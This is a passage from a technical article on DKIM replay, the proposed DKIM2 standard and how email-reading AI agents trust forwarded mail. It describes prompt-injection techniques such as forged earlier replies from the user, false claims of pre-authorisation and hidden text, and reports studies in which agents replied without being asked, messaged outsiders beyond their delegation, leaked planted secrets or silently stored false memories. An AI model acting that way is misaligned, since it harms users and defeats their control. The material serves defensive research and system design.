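The restriction on names affects the words in one template but does not prevent anyone from re-sending a genuine Google alert. Google can't tie an alert to its recipient on its own because the standard has no place to specify one. EasyDMARC's staff wrote in August 2025 that attackers could use other remaining gaps in similar ways, but did not describe those gaps.

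Attackers had exploited PayPal in a similar way earlier in 2025, using its "gift address" option to send false purchase confirmations, as SC Media's *Google OAuth vulnerability exploited in advanced phishing attack* mentions. They typed their text into an address field, PayPal emailed them a signed confirmation that included it, and they forwarded the confirmation to a mailing list of targets. Daily Security Review dates this to March, while Moonlock's *Convincing phishing campaign is spoofing a Google email* (2025) dates it to February and notes that the emails came from PayPal's own servers and passed DKIM. PayPal's address field and Google's application name field both let a customer enter long free text that the company's server would repeat under the company's signature, and attackers could exploit any other service that does this.

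### Why a receiver cannot tell replay from forwarding

DKIM replay started as a spammer's technique. Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, engineers from Google, Fastmail and elsewhere, wrote in the draft *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (2023) that DKIM's designers had considered replay a hypothetical concern but that it had since become commonplace. The draft expired in January 2024 without becoming a standard, but its analysis applies directly to the Google alert.

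In the usual version, a spammer opens an account at a mail provider with a good reputation and sends one spam message to his own mailbox. The provider signs the message, and he re-sends the signed copy to thousands or millions of people. Filters let it through because of the provider's good reputation. Eventually they lower that reputation, and ordinary mail from the provider's other customers begins to land in spam folders.

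Chuang and colleagues argue that current standards offer no way to detect or prevent replay. An individual replayed message has the same features as some legitimate forwarded mail. When a graduate's old university address forwards a letter to her present mailbox, the envelope contains the new address, the To line contains the old one, SPF does not match the From domain, and the DKIM signature is valid. A later protocol, ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), in which each forwarder signs a record of the checks it saw pass, does not solve the problem, because it is based on DKIM and its signed records can be replayed too.

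The number of servers a message has passed through is not much of a guide either. EasyDMARC's staff gave readers conflicting answers about it. In May 2025 they wrote that the count is not a reliable signal because ordinary mail often takes many hops, but in July they called a long route a good indicator of replay. The May answer fits better with the problem statement.

Message volume is a more useful signal, and Crocker and colleagues suggest that large receivers look for unusual numbers of messages with the same signature. They note that an attacker could abuse this by re-sending a victim's genuine mail in bulk to make the victim look like a spammer. Counting is unlikely to help against a targeted attack such as the one on Johnson, because a few dozen copies of one alert are fewer than many mailing lists produce in a day.

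### Expiry

DKIM has always let signers include the time of signing (t=) and an expiry time (x=). Both are inside the signed data, so a replayer cannot alter them without breaking the signature, but a receiver does not have to act on them. EasyDMARC's staff told a reader that DKIM has no timestamp check, and the SANS podcast suggested that an attacker could backdate the email, but neither claim is quite right.

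The rule on expired signatures became weaker as the DKIM standard was drafted. A draft in the IETF DKIM mailing list's *Attempted text for x=* (2006) stated that verifiers must not accept a signature after its expiry time, but the final text of 2011 states only that they "MAY" consider it invalid. Both versions note that the x= tag, which sets the expiry time, "is not intended as an anti-replay defense". A participant in the IETF DKIM mailing list (2006) suggested explaining that the tag was meant to indicate when a key or signature had expired. In the IETF DKIM mailing list's *x= and DKIM replay* (2022), Evan Burke asked why the note was there, since expiry seemed to him at least a possible defence.

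The example signature in RFC 6376 expires exactly five days after signing. A much shorter limit would cause failures for legitimate messages that wait in a queue while a server is down, and for mail that a person or program forwards later. Chuang and colleagues see a limit to how far a signer can shorten the period, because "bad actors are quite good at taking action very quickly". The attackers in the Google case would not have needed to act quickly, because a forwarding rule sends the alert on as soon as it arrives, and they decided when Google signed. If one alert expired, they could trigger another. Expiry would still be useful against a spammer who wants to use one signed message for weeks.

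### Key rotation

A domain can also stop its old signatures from verifying by removing the public key from the DNS. Abnormal AI's statement that an attacker can replay a signed email indefinitely is true only while the key remains published. EasyDMARC recommends changing keys at least every 30 days for high-risk domains. If the selector in Google's alert, 20230601, is a date, that key was nearly two years old at the time of the attack.

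Key rotation has the same weakness as expiry, since 30 days is far longer than an attacker needs, and it is less precise. The domain must leave the old key in place for a while, or mail still in transit will fail verification. Withdrawing the key immediately after an attack would disown the replayed message. But large domains use one key for many users, as Crocker and colleagues point out, so it would also disown every other message signed with that key that receivers have yet to verify.

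### Signing more header fields

A replayer can change any field that the signature does not cover. Chuang and colleagues mention spammers who add new To and Subject lines where the signer left them out. Signing these fields prevents this. A signer can also list a field once more than it occurs, for example "from" twice in a message with one From line, so that the signature fails if anyone adds a second. These measures mainly cause problems for mailing lists, which often change the subject and so break the signature.

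Signing more fields would not have stopped the Google attack, because the attackers did not need to change any of them. Crocker and colleagues acknowledge that a signature covering the core of a message remains valid when someone sends the message to new recipients. The receiver can compare a signed To line with the envelope, but blind copies also fail this comparison, as they do with S/MIME letters, and so does a letter to the graduate's old university address.

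The SANS podcast suggested that Google put the recipient's name in the subject, as in "Security alert for" followed by a name. The subject is normally among the signed fields, so the signature would then cover a readable statement of who the message was for. This would probably have made some victims suspicious. But the attackers chose the name of their own account, so they could have picked a misleading one. One of the domains they used began with "googl-mail-smtp-out", which many people would take for part of Google's own equipment.

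### Remedies that need changes elsewhere

Chuang and colleagues also consider four measures that would require new behaviour from signers, receivers or every server in between.

| Measure | Effect on a replayed message | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Include the envelope recipient in the signature | The signature fails at every address the signer did not choose | Ordinary forwarding fails too, and a message to several people may need a separate copy for each |
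| Count how often the same signature arrives | A large receiver can spot a mass mailing | Mailing lists look similar, and small attacks go unnoticed |
| Remove the signature when delivering to a mailbox | The mailbox owner has no signed copy to re-send | An attacker can choose a provider that leaves it in place |
| Have each server sign the domain it is sending to next | The receiver sees that the message was meant for another domain | Every server on the route must take part |

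Signing the envelope recipient is the closest equivalent to the audience field. The drawback, according to the draft, is that this would detect replay without distinguishing it from other forwarding. Signing at each hop avoids this problem because a legitimate forwarder can add a signature for the next destination. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a successor to DKIM, still in development, in which the signature also covers details of the message's transmission.

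### What an agent would conclude

Suppose an agent had been managing Johnson's mailbox under a trusted-author rule that accepts instructions from any known domain with a DKIM pass. The message would have passed DKIM for accounts.google.com, and DMARC would have confirmed that the From address belonged to the same organisation. The agent would have concluded that Google was notifying Johnson of a subpoena and asking him to respond through a link. It might then have opened the link, which was on a google.com address and would also have satisfied a simple trusted-link rule. If it had access to his password, it might have signed in.

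Its conclusion would have been wrong about both the addressee and the author, and the DKIM result contains no information on either. An attacker who expected an agent to read the alert could also have replaced the subpoena story with a prompt injection, and Google would have signed it.

An agent could in some ways do better than a person. Blank space hid the rest of Google's notification from human readers, but a program that reads the whole text would find a routine sentence about an application's new access to an account directly after the news of a subpoena. A good model might notice the mismatch, but this is a weak defence because the attackers control most of the text and can explain the odd sentence away.

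Conditions that code can check are more dependable. The strict rule that Gillmor and colleagues propose for programs works here too, if the agent requires its user's own address in a signed To field. Google's alert had the attackers' "me@" address there, so the agent would have ignored it, provided that Google's signature covered the field. The agent would also ignore blind copies and forwarded mail, which is acceptable if a person still reads them. For more protection, the company that runs the agent can also limit what the agent does in response to email. It can decide that a security alert may only cause the agent to notify the user, whatever instructions the alert contains, and that the agent never follows links or enters passwords because of an email.

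The To rule fails when the service itself writes to the victim. Many services let a customer invite someone by email and add a personal note. The service signs the invitation, including the note, and sends it to the victim. The To field is correct and nothing has been replayed, but a stranger wrote the note. DKIM treats the whole body as one string of bytes, so it can't show which part the stranger wrote. The service could mark the customer's text in the body, and its signature would protect the marking, but the agent would still have to follow the marking while reading the note.

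## How DKIM2 signs the recipient into every hop of an email

A DKIM signature stays valid whatever address the message is sent to, because it does not cover the envelope. DKIM2, the planned successor, includes the envelope in the signed data. Each domain that sends or forwards a message signs the address it is sending to, so the receiving server can check whether the message was meant for it.

*DKIM2 Why DKIM needs replacing, and what a replacement would look like* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2024) gave the reasons for a new design. Clayton and colleagues published a first specification in August 2025, and the IETF's DKIM working group had its own version by March 2026. Version 09, dated 1 November 2026, is still a working draft, which the group intends for the standards track. The IETF has not approved it, and it expires on 5 May 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

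The rules are still changing. Version 07 removed two flags that let a sender ask forwarders not to alter a message or not to send it to several addresses. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026), a companion draft from September, still includes advice for senders on how to use them.

### Two new header fields

A Message-Instance field holds a hash of the message's header fields and a hash of its body. A DKIM2-Signature field describes one hop, the transfer of a message from one domain to the next. Its signature covers the field itself and all earlier fields of both kinds. Since these include the hashes, the signature also protects the body and all the header fields except some, such as those that servers add in transit. A signer can no longer leave out To or Subject, as it could under DKIM.

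These are the main tags of a DKIM2-Signature field:

| Tag | What the signer records | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| i= | The number of this signature, starting at 1 | The numbers have no gaps or duplicates |
| d= | The signing domain | The domain's public key fits the signature |
| mf= | The envelope sender for this hop | The address belongs to the signing domain and, in the latest signature, equals the envelope sender on arrival |
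| rt= | The envelope recipient or recipients for this hop | In the latest signature, the list includes every address the message arrives for |
| t= | The time of signing | The time is neither too old nor in the future |
| nd= | The next signing domain, in place of mf= and rt= | The next signature comes from exactly that domain |
| f= | Flags, for example "exploded" | The first signature does not contain "exploded"; in later ones the flag can affect delivery |
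| n= | Up to 64 characters for the signer's own use | Nothing |

A further rule links each signature to the one before it. The return address in mf= must belong to a domain that the previous signature listed as a recipient in rt=, so only a domain that received the message can validly send it on. Clayton and colleagues call the resulting sequence the chain of custody.

### One message, three hops

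Suppose Alice writes to a gardening club's mailing list. Carol subscribes with her old university address, which forwards her mail to her present mailbox. The message makes three hops and collects three signatures. (In a real message, the addresses are in base64, an encoding in plain characters, and the time is a count of seconds since 1970.)

| Tag | Alice to the list | List to the university address | University address to Carol's mailbox |
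|---|---|---|---|
| i= | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| d= | author.example | list.example | alumni.example |
| mf= | alice@author.example | bounces@list.example | bounces@alumni.example |
| rt= | garden@list.example | carol@alumni.example | carol@mail.example |
| t= | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:01 | Monday 09:02 |
| f= | none | exploded | none |

The list sets "exploded" because it received one message and sends copies to more than one address. It also changes the message. Alice's subject was "Meeting moved" and her body was a single line. The list puts "[garden]" in front of the subject, adds a List-Id field and appends a footer to the body. It therefore adds a second Message-Instance field with new hashes and a recipe, a set of instructions for restoring the previous version:

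`{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Meeting moved"]}], "list-id": []}, "b": [{"c": [1, 1]}]}`

The "h" part restores the old subject and removes List-Id. The "b" part copies only line 1 of the body. The university changes nothing, so it adds a signature but no new hashes.

Carol's mail server then makes these checks:

1. It compares the envelope with the mf= and rt= tags of the latest signature. The addresses must match in full, including the part before the @.
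2. It follows the chain. The university's return address must belong to the domain that the list sent to, and the list's return address to the domain that Alice's server sent to.
3. It checks the timestamps and the three signatures.
4. It hashes the message as it arrived and compares the result with the second Message-Instance field. Then it applies the recipe and compares the restored message with the first.
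5. It checks that the address in the From line fits the domain of the first signature, because nobody has changed that line since Alice sent the message.

If every check succeeds, the result is PASS. Under DKIM, the footer would have broken Alice's signature, and mailing lists often put a different address in the From line so that the message passes DMARC. With DKIM2, the list could leave Alice's address in place. Herr still recommends that forwarders keep rewriting the From line for domains that publish a DMARC record, because DMARC does not yet accept DKIM2 as authentication.

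The nd= tag is for forwarders that receive mail at one domain and send it from another. If a contractor handled the university's forwarding from forward.example, the third signature would come from alumni.example and contain nd=forward.example. A fourth signature, from forward.example, would contain the addresses. The contractor would need a private key for the university's domain, which the university would authorise by publishing the matching public key in the DNS.

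DKIM2 can handle blind copies because rt= records the envelope recipient, not the address in the To line. A server must not show a blind recipient's address in anyone else's copy.

### The Google alert under the new rules

If Google had signed the April 2025 alert with DKIM2, its signature would have included d=accounts.google.com and, in rt=, the attackers' own "me@" address. The attackers would have had five options:

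| What the attackers do | Result at the victim's server |
|---|---|
| Re-send the alert unchanged | FAIL, because the victim's address is not in rt= |
| Put the victim's address into rt= | FAIL, because the change breaks Google's signature |
| Remove Google's DKIM2 fields and sign the alert as their own message | FAIL, because their domain does not fit the Google address in the From line |
| Add a second signature as a forwarder | PASS, with the attackers' domain in the chain |
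| Remove the DKIM2 fields and keep Google's old DKIM signature | No DKIM2 result, and DKIM and DMARC pass as they did in 2025 |

Forwarding still produces a PASS because Google addressed the alert to the attackers' domain, and the owner of a domain may forward what it receives. However, the attackers would have to sign with that domain, and every later service that changed the envelope would have to sign too. They could not avoid this by collecting the alert at a mailbox with a large provider, because they would then need either the provider's key or its forwarding service, which the provider can restrict.

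The receiving server can therefore consider the attackers' domain as well as Google's. Clayton and colleagues let each receiver decide whether to accept such a message. A domain name that resembles Google's might mislead a person, but the resemblance wouldn't improve its reputation with a filter. But a newly registered domain may have no reputation at all, and the same is true of many small, honest forwarders.

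Removing the DKIM2 fields is the more serious weakness for the next few years. Herr expects adoption to be gradual and recommends that senders sign with both DKIM and DKIM2 until almost everyone supports the new version. Until then, receivers should not reject a message just because it has no DKIM2 signature. He suggests extra scrutiny when a message with only a DKIM signature appears to come from a domain that normally signs with DKIM2, which requires the receiver to know which domains do so.

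### Counting copies

Clayton and colleagues define DKIM replay as a large-scale attack, and their main method of detecting it is for large mail providers to count copies. A provider treats two messages as the same if the hashes in their first Message-Instance fields match, and it looks for copies that have more than one signature and so came through an intermediary. Many such copies without an "exploded" flag suggest a replay. If the flag is present, the provider can see which domain claims to have sent the copies and decide whether that is plausible, as it would be for a mailing list but not for an unknown domain.

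According to the draft, counting does not help a system that receives only one replayed copy. Most receivers may have been in this position during the attack on Johnson. Attackers can also trigger a new alert for each victim. Each alert would have its own date and therefore its own hash, so no two would count as copies of the same message.

Legitimate copies can also look suspicious. If several recipients of a newsletter forward it to mailboxes at one provider, the provider sees repeated copies that came through intermediaries. Clayton and colleagues expect malicious replays to be sent in large enough numbers to tell them apart from this case, which seems reasonable for spam.

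### The nonce and the age limit

The n= tag is called a nonce, but verifiers do not check whether a signer has used its value before, so it does not prevent a message from being replayed. Clayton and colleagues let the signer use the value for any purpose, such as looking up a database record when a failure notice comes back.

Under section 14.3 of the draft, a message fails verification if a domain created any of its signatures more than 14 days before the receiving server accepted it, or if a timestamp is more than one day ahead of that moment. The age limit applies to every signature, so a forwarder can't make an old message pass by adding a new one. Unlike DKIM's expiry time, the limit is a fixed part of verification, but it doesn't stop attackers who forward an alert immediately.

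The limit also makes single use easier to enforce. A receiver could keep the first pair of hashes from every message it has acted on and refuse to act on that pair again. It would need to keep each pair for only 15 days, because a signature dated a day ahead remains acceptable for that long. The draft does not require this, but one reason it gives for the limit is that stored data can be safely discarded.

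The finance director emails the payments agent and copies the supplier. If the supplier re-sends the email a month later, the age limit stops it. A replay the same afternoon can pass every check that DKIM2 requires, and DKIM2 has no field for an email's purpose. If the director's server lists both recipients in the rt= tag of every copy, the supplier can re-send his copy unchanged, with the director's return address in the envelope and no signature of his own. If each copy lists only its own recipient, the supplier's domain has to sign as a forwarder. Storing the email's pair of hashes would prevent a second payment in both cases, but a rule against forwarded instructions would prevent it only when the supplier's domain has to sign.

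### What ARC taught

Before DKIM2, the IETF published ARC in 2019 as an experiment in which forwarders add signed records to a chain. It was meant to let a receiver accept mail that failed DMARC because a mailing list had altered it. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) proposes ending the experiment. It became a draft of the DMARC working group on 22 April 2026, according to the IETF's record.

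They report that ARC was useful within a single organisation, whose operators already trusted their own servers. Between organisations without that trust, a receiver could verify that certain forwarders had handled a message but still had to decide whether to believe them. That required a reputation system for thousands of forwarders, which nobody managed to build. Even early adopters relied on lists of forwarders whose statements they always or mostly accepted. ARC also didn't record what a forwarder had changed, so a receiver couldn't tell a harmless footer from a rewritten message.

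Opinions in the working group differed at first. Seth (2026) wrote in January that he had seen evidence of strong adoption. In a message of 1 February, Seth Blank was more comfortable with retiring ARC before the IETF publishes a successor. *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (Brotman, 2026) replies to that message. CaptainDNS (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that iCloud, Gmail and Microsoft 365 still use ARC.

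DKIM2 adds a signed envelope and a record of changes, both of which ARC lacked. Herr warns that a dishonest forwarder could still construct a consistent but misleading history, and advises receivers to weigh the trustworthiness of each domain that altered the message.

### The dispute over recipes

In *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface*, Moccia (2026) proposes making only part of DKIM2 mandatory. A milter (mail filter) is an add-on program that checks or changes mail without modifying the mail server's software. SPF, DKIM, DMARC and, to a lesser extent, ARC all spread through milters. The mandatory "core" would contain the signed envelope, the chain of custody and a record of changes to header fields, while recipes for the body would be optional.

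Moccia argues that the core can run in a milter that stores nothing between connections, whereas a program that writes body recipes needs shared storage. This matters most to universities, small internet providers and other operators with few engineers to spare for mail. He also doubts that body recipes would achieve much. Security gateways, which remove attachments or rewrite links, alter messages more than most other systems, and he thinks they are the least likely to write recipes. The draft lets them use a null recipe, which declares that nobody can restore the earlier body. He thinks everyone would have to deal with the added complexity, but it would help only where all the intermediaries cooperate.

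His remaining objection is about privacy. If a company's filter removes a card number from an email, a full recipe would put the number in the header, where every later recipient could read it. He thinks this may conflict with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

John Levine, who co-wrote the proposal to retire ARC, rejected the profile on the IETF DKIM mailing list in April 2026. Experienced milter authors had told the group that they saw no problem in implementing all of DKIM2 as a milter, so he considered the basic assumption wrong. He also objected to the claim that a receiver could judge mail from a list by its chain of custody alone. ARC was supposed to do that, he wrote, and "we know from extensive experience that it doesn't work". He found the privacy argument implausible because the recipient was going to get the message anyway, though he said he was no expert in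 European law.

Moccia replied that ARC's main weakness was the missing envelope, which the core includes. He added that if the chain were useless, the full specification would be too, since a recipe can't be attributed to anyone without the chain. On privacy, he said he was concerned about content that an intermediary had deliberately removed and that the recipient was never going to get.

Each is right about a different problem. The signed envelope stops an unsigned replay to a new address, and recipes would have added nothing against the Google attackers, who did not change the alert. For mailing lists, Levine has the better argument. A signed envelope helps a receiver establish that Alice's message went to the list, but not which words are still hers. With a recipe, the receiver can restore her text and check it against her domain's signature without having to trust the list.

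Moccia's privacy concern has had some effect. Herr now recommends null recipes for systems that remove confidential data or malicious attachments, and asks receivers not to penalize gateways known to be legitimate for using them. But a message with a null recipe can't get a PASS, and Clayton and colleagues expect gateways to use one only where they have a contract with the next recipient. Receivers would need a list of intermediaries they trust, as they did with ARC.

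### Whose words are in the body

Recipes also change what a valid result means, because DKIM2 lets a forwarder alter the signed body if it declares the change, whereas any such alteration broke a DKIM signature. An attacker who receives a genuine Google alert could replace all of its text with his own, supply a recipe that restores Google's version, and sign as a forwarder. Under the draft's rules, this message would get a PASS with Google's address still in the From line. Clayton and colleagues state that a PASS does not mean the declared changes are harmless.

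A trusted-author rule that accepts any message with a DKIM2 PASS and an approved From address would therefore be unsafe, because the agent could mistake the attacker's text for Google's. The company running the agent can avoid this by using code to undo the recipes and pass on only the original text, or to label each addition with the domain that made it. Either method separates authors more reliably than the ">" marks in a quoted reply, because the signatures protect the record of who changed what.

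For instructions that can move money, the company could be stricter and accept only messages with a single signature and the agent's own address in rt=. This would exclude the forwarded Google alert, mailing lists and honest automatic forwarding, though a person could still read those messages. It would not exclude the supplier's replay if his copy also lists the agent in rt=, so the company would still need the stored hashes. The agent must get the result of the signature check directly from its own mail server, because the Authentication-Results field, where servers often record such results, is unsigned and anyone on the route could have added one.

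Recipes cover only changes made after the first signature, so even a perfect reconstruction of the 2025 alert would attribute the attackers' text to Google. The same limit applies when a person forwards a message by hand, because the mail program creates a new message and the forwarder's domain adds the first signature to a body that already includes the old text.

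## A forwarded thread sent to an agent that trusts the forwarder

Maria works in purchasing at the finance director's company. A supplier emails her about a late delivery, and she forwards his email to the company's purchasing agent with the words "Can you deal with this?" She is on the agent's list of trusted senders. Her domain signs the message, the agent is the recipient she intended, and the message arrives within a minute. Every check that DKIM2 requires succeeds, and a check on a signed audience, nonce and expiry would succeed too. But Maria wrote only five words of the message. In the other two hundred, the supplier apologises for the delay, asks for confirmation of a new delivery date and mentions that his company has changed its bank account.

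### Three ways of forwarding

Maria can pass the email on in three ways, and each leaves the agent with different evidence.

With automatic forwarding, a rule in Maria's mailbox sends the original message on, with the supplier still in the From line. The signature from his domain stays valid as long as no server on the way changes the signed parts. Maria adds no words, and the message may reach the agent before she has read it.

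When Maria forwards the thread inline, her mail program starts a new message, copies the supplier's text into the body below her own and puts her address in the From line. It does not copy the old header, which contains the supplier's signature, and that signature would not match the new body anyway. Maria's domain signs the new message.

When Maria forwards the message as an attachment, her program puts the whole original, including its header, inside the new message as a separate part. Her domain's signature covers both texts, and the supplier's signature is still inside the attachment. The agent's verifier can check the supplier's signature if Maria's program kept the attachment unaltered and the supplier's domain still publishes the key.

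| Method | What code can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The supplier's domain signed the text and, with DKIM2, which domains passed it on | Whether Maria has read it or wants anything done |
| Inline | Maria's domain signed the whole body | Whether the supplier wrote the lower part, and whether anyone has changed or shortened it |
| Attachment | Maria's domain signed the message, and the supplier's domain signed the attached part | What Maria wants the agent to do with the attached part |

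An attachment also gives code a reliable boundary between the two authors' text, because mail software can tell where each part of a message ends. But the verifier needs special rules for attachments. It can't repeat the SPF check because the original message's envelope is gone. If the supplier's domain used DKIM2, the rt= tag should contain Maria's address, not the agent's. The 14-day age limit should run from the day she received the email, a date only her mail server can confirm.

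Under a trusted-author rule, the agent ignores the automatically forwarded email because the supplier isn't on its list. It accepts the inline version as Maria's message, although, of the three methods, inline forwarding gives the weakest evidence of who wrote the supplier's text.

### Marks that anyone can type

In an inline forward, the mail program usually marks the boundary with a line such as "Forwarded message", followed by the old sender, date and subject. These lines are ordinary text in the body. Maria's domain signs them along with her question, and the signature does not show whether a program inserted them or a person typed them. The supplier can type the same lines into his own email and put a message below them that Maria never wrote. When she forwards his email, her domain signs the forged message too. Hidden text like the text Müller and colleagues placed in quoted replies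 can reach the agent in the same way.

Forwarding as an attachment only partly solves this problem. The supplier's signature proves that his domain sent the text, including any older thread he quotes in it, but not that the older thread is genuine.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested such forgeries on an email assistant whose user had asked it only to read and summarise mail. An attacking model wrote emails to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them in response to the assistant's behaviour. It had three independent attempts at each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 revisions per attempt. The assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent the reply in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% when it received the original emails, which claimed permission but had not been revised in this way.

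Most often, the attacking model invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had identified one of the original emails as a prompt injection. After the attacker added a forged reply from the user, Claude treated the permission claimed in that email as something she had "explicitly stated". Some forgeries were dated after the user's real restriction, so she appeared to have changed her mind.

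A supplier could rarely revise his email 15 times while watching the agent's responses, so the 96.7% overstates the danger from a single attempt. But the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

### Claims that permission already exists

A sender can also claim permission without forging a quotation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in one clause. In one pair, a colleague from the contracts department writes either that company policy has "pre-authorized" the assistant to send acknowledgements or that an automated reply would be fine. Two filters that Meta trained to detect prompt injections, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart,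 where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising, since the filters receive only the email, and whether the claim is true depends on what the user has permitted.

The researchers then gave the emails to two agents whose user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and to 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%, respectively. The false claim raised the reply rate by only a few percentage points. The larger failure was that both agents often replied without being asked. When the user asked for replies, both sent them in more than 97% of cases.

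Neither SecAlign nor the ordinary Llama model sent anything in response to 4,300 more obvious prompt injections that people had written for an earlier competition. SecAlign's training may have taught it to ignore text that looks like an attack, but not to check whether the user wanted a reply. The supplier's email to Maria doesn't look like an attack.

### What "deal with this" adopts

Maria's sentence could reasonably mean that she wants the agent to file the email, answer it, do everything the supplier asks, or work out what needs doing and tell her. A colleague would probably confirm the delivery date and ask her about the bank account. That judgement depends on knowing how the company handles changes to bank details, which the message does not mention.

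OpenAI and Anthropic have general rules for such cases. In the 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs have no authority by default. A model should treat instructions in them as information unless someone with authority delegates authority to them in unquoted instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) takes a similar position. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider them when deciding how to carry out what the user wants.

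Both rules make Maria's intention decisive, but neither settles what she has delegated. An agent usually reads mail through a tool, so Maria's question reaches the model as tool output, just like the supplier's text. Neither has any authority under OpenAI's default, so the company has to tell the agent to follow instructions from approved senders. If it tells the agent to follow "emails from Maria", the instruction also covers the supplier's text that she forwards.

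The company can be more precise if code separates the two texts before the model reads them. For an attachment, code can pass Maria's part to the model as an instruction and the supplier's part as data. For an inline forward, it has to guess the boundary from the "Forwarded message" line, and a wrong guess either discards some of Maria's words or gives the supplier her authority.

### When the colleague asks for too much

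Even a request that the trusted forwarder wrote herself may exceed her authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian constructed 100 scenarios in which an agent assists a manager, and a colleague forwards the agent an email from an outsider. The colleague's own message contains two requests. The manager has authorised one, such as updating a tracker, but has not approved the other, which is to send the outsider a message, such as confirming a commitment to a vendor.

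All three models tested usually completed the authorised task. Without an explicit limit on outside communication, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote to the outsider in 6 of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the manager added that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

The sender in these scenarios was a real colleague, and nobody forged anything. The agents seem to have treated permission for one request as permission for everything in the thread. One sentence from the manager limiting that permission largely solved the problem, so companies should state such limits. But the researchers note that people usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language, and that too broad a limit makes an agent less useful.

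Agents also do better when they have seen earlier requests from the same sender. In another of their tests, a user delegated a type of task, and a known sender later asked for something outside it. With no earlier requests to compare, the models complied in 29.9% to 36.2% of cases. After the agent had seen up to ten legitimate requests from the sender, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. An attacker who can influence the early requests could use them to widen what the agent treats as normal.

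### How much a familiar name counts

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on mail that appeared to come from trusted senders. Their main platform was OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use its owner's files, email and other software. They built 120 test cases in five professional settings and put the attack in an email in a third of them. Each case was a conversation of up to 64 turns, and the agent did more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it encountered the harmful text. They ran each case three times and used the majority result. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the entire harmful action.

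Email attacks succeeded in 45.0% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60.0% with Kimi K2.5, 67.5% with DeepSeek V3 and 75.0% with GPT-5.1. The success rate also depended on the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 62.5% on Nanobot, a lightweight agent framework, and 58.3% on NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running OpenClaw in a restricted environment.

The most informative result for Maria's case comes from a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of eight cases, an attacker tried to obtain five planted secrets. The agent leaked all 40 secrets when the workspace listed colleagues by name and those names matched the senders of the harmful emails. It leaked 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the harmful text unchanged. The researchers conclude that the agent decides whom to trust in large part by matching the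 sender to a known colleague. The difference is large, though the test covered only eight cases.

The sender's role mattered more than their rank. In one case an attacker obtained the data by posing as the treasurer but not by posing as the chief financial officer. The researchers attribute this to the agent considering whether that person would plausibly make that request. By that standard, Maria is an ideal source for a request about a supplier. The benchmark does not cover forwarded threads, but it gives some idea of how much her name might make an agent trust the text below it.

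A matching name is also easy to fake. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) explains that a sender can write almost anything in the From field, and mail programs cannot rely on DMARC to have stopped every false address. Whether an agent can notice a fake depends on its mail tool. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how software between the mailbox and the model retrieves messages and assembles the model's prompt. If that software passes on the From line but not the results of the DKIM and DMARC checks, the model cannot tell whether a message really came from Maria.

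### A system that accepts mail from one address

*MERIDIAN* (2026) describes a system that does this check with care. A website sends visitors' requests by email to a designer's mailbox, where software that includes language models processes them. The program accepts a message only if it meets three conditions:

- The sender's address is the website's own sending address.
- The subject begins with a fixed prefix.
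- The designer's mail provider has recorded a valid DKIM signature for the website's domain.

The program reads the third result only from the topmost Authentication-Results field, which the provider adds on receipt, because anyone on the route can add such a field. It also doesn't simply search the field for the expected words, because the sender can influence some of its contents.

This is a trusted-author rule with a single approved author, and it reliably excludes mail from elsewhere. But the website accepts requests from anyone, so the check cannot show who wrote the request, as *MERIDIAN* acknowledges. Like Maria, the website vouches for the delivery of a stranger's words. The designer therefore treats the content as untrusted even after the check succeeds. For example, the program restricts the folder names it accepts, because they come from outside and it later writes them into a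 permission rule for a language model. If it cannot interpret a model's answer, it stops and notifies the designer.

A company that lets employees instruct an agent by email could follow the same principle. The approved-sender check would determine whether the agent opens a task, and separate rules would determine what it may do in response to the text.

Limiting the agent to filing the email is safer than letting it act, but it still carries some risk. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single email can lead an agent to store a false statement in its long-term memory, hide this from the user and act on the statement in a later session. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases with OpenClaw and GPT-5.4 when the agent was checking mail in the background. By the later session, the agent may no longer have any record that the statement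 came from a forwarded email.

### Whom the sentence addresses

Another defence checks whom each sentence was written for. A supplier normally writes to Maria, so a passage in his email that gives orders to an AI system is suspicious. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a program that examines an agent's actions before they take effect. The program first looks at the pattern of the agent's tool calls and the source of each value, such as a bank account number. It then compares sensitive values with a list from earlier legitimate runs, and refers the remaining doubtful cases to a second language model that acts as judge.

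The judge reads the user's request, the proposed action and extracts from the outside text. It answers four questions:

1. What kind of content does this source normally contain?
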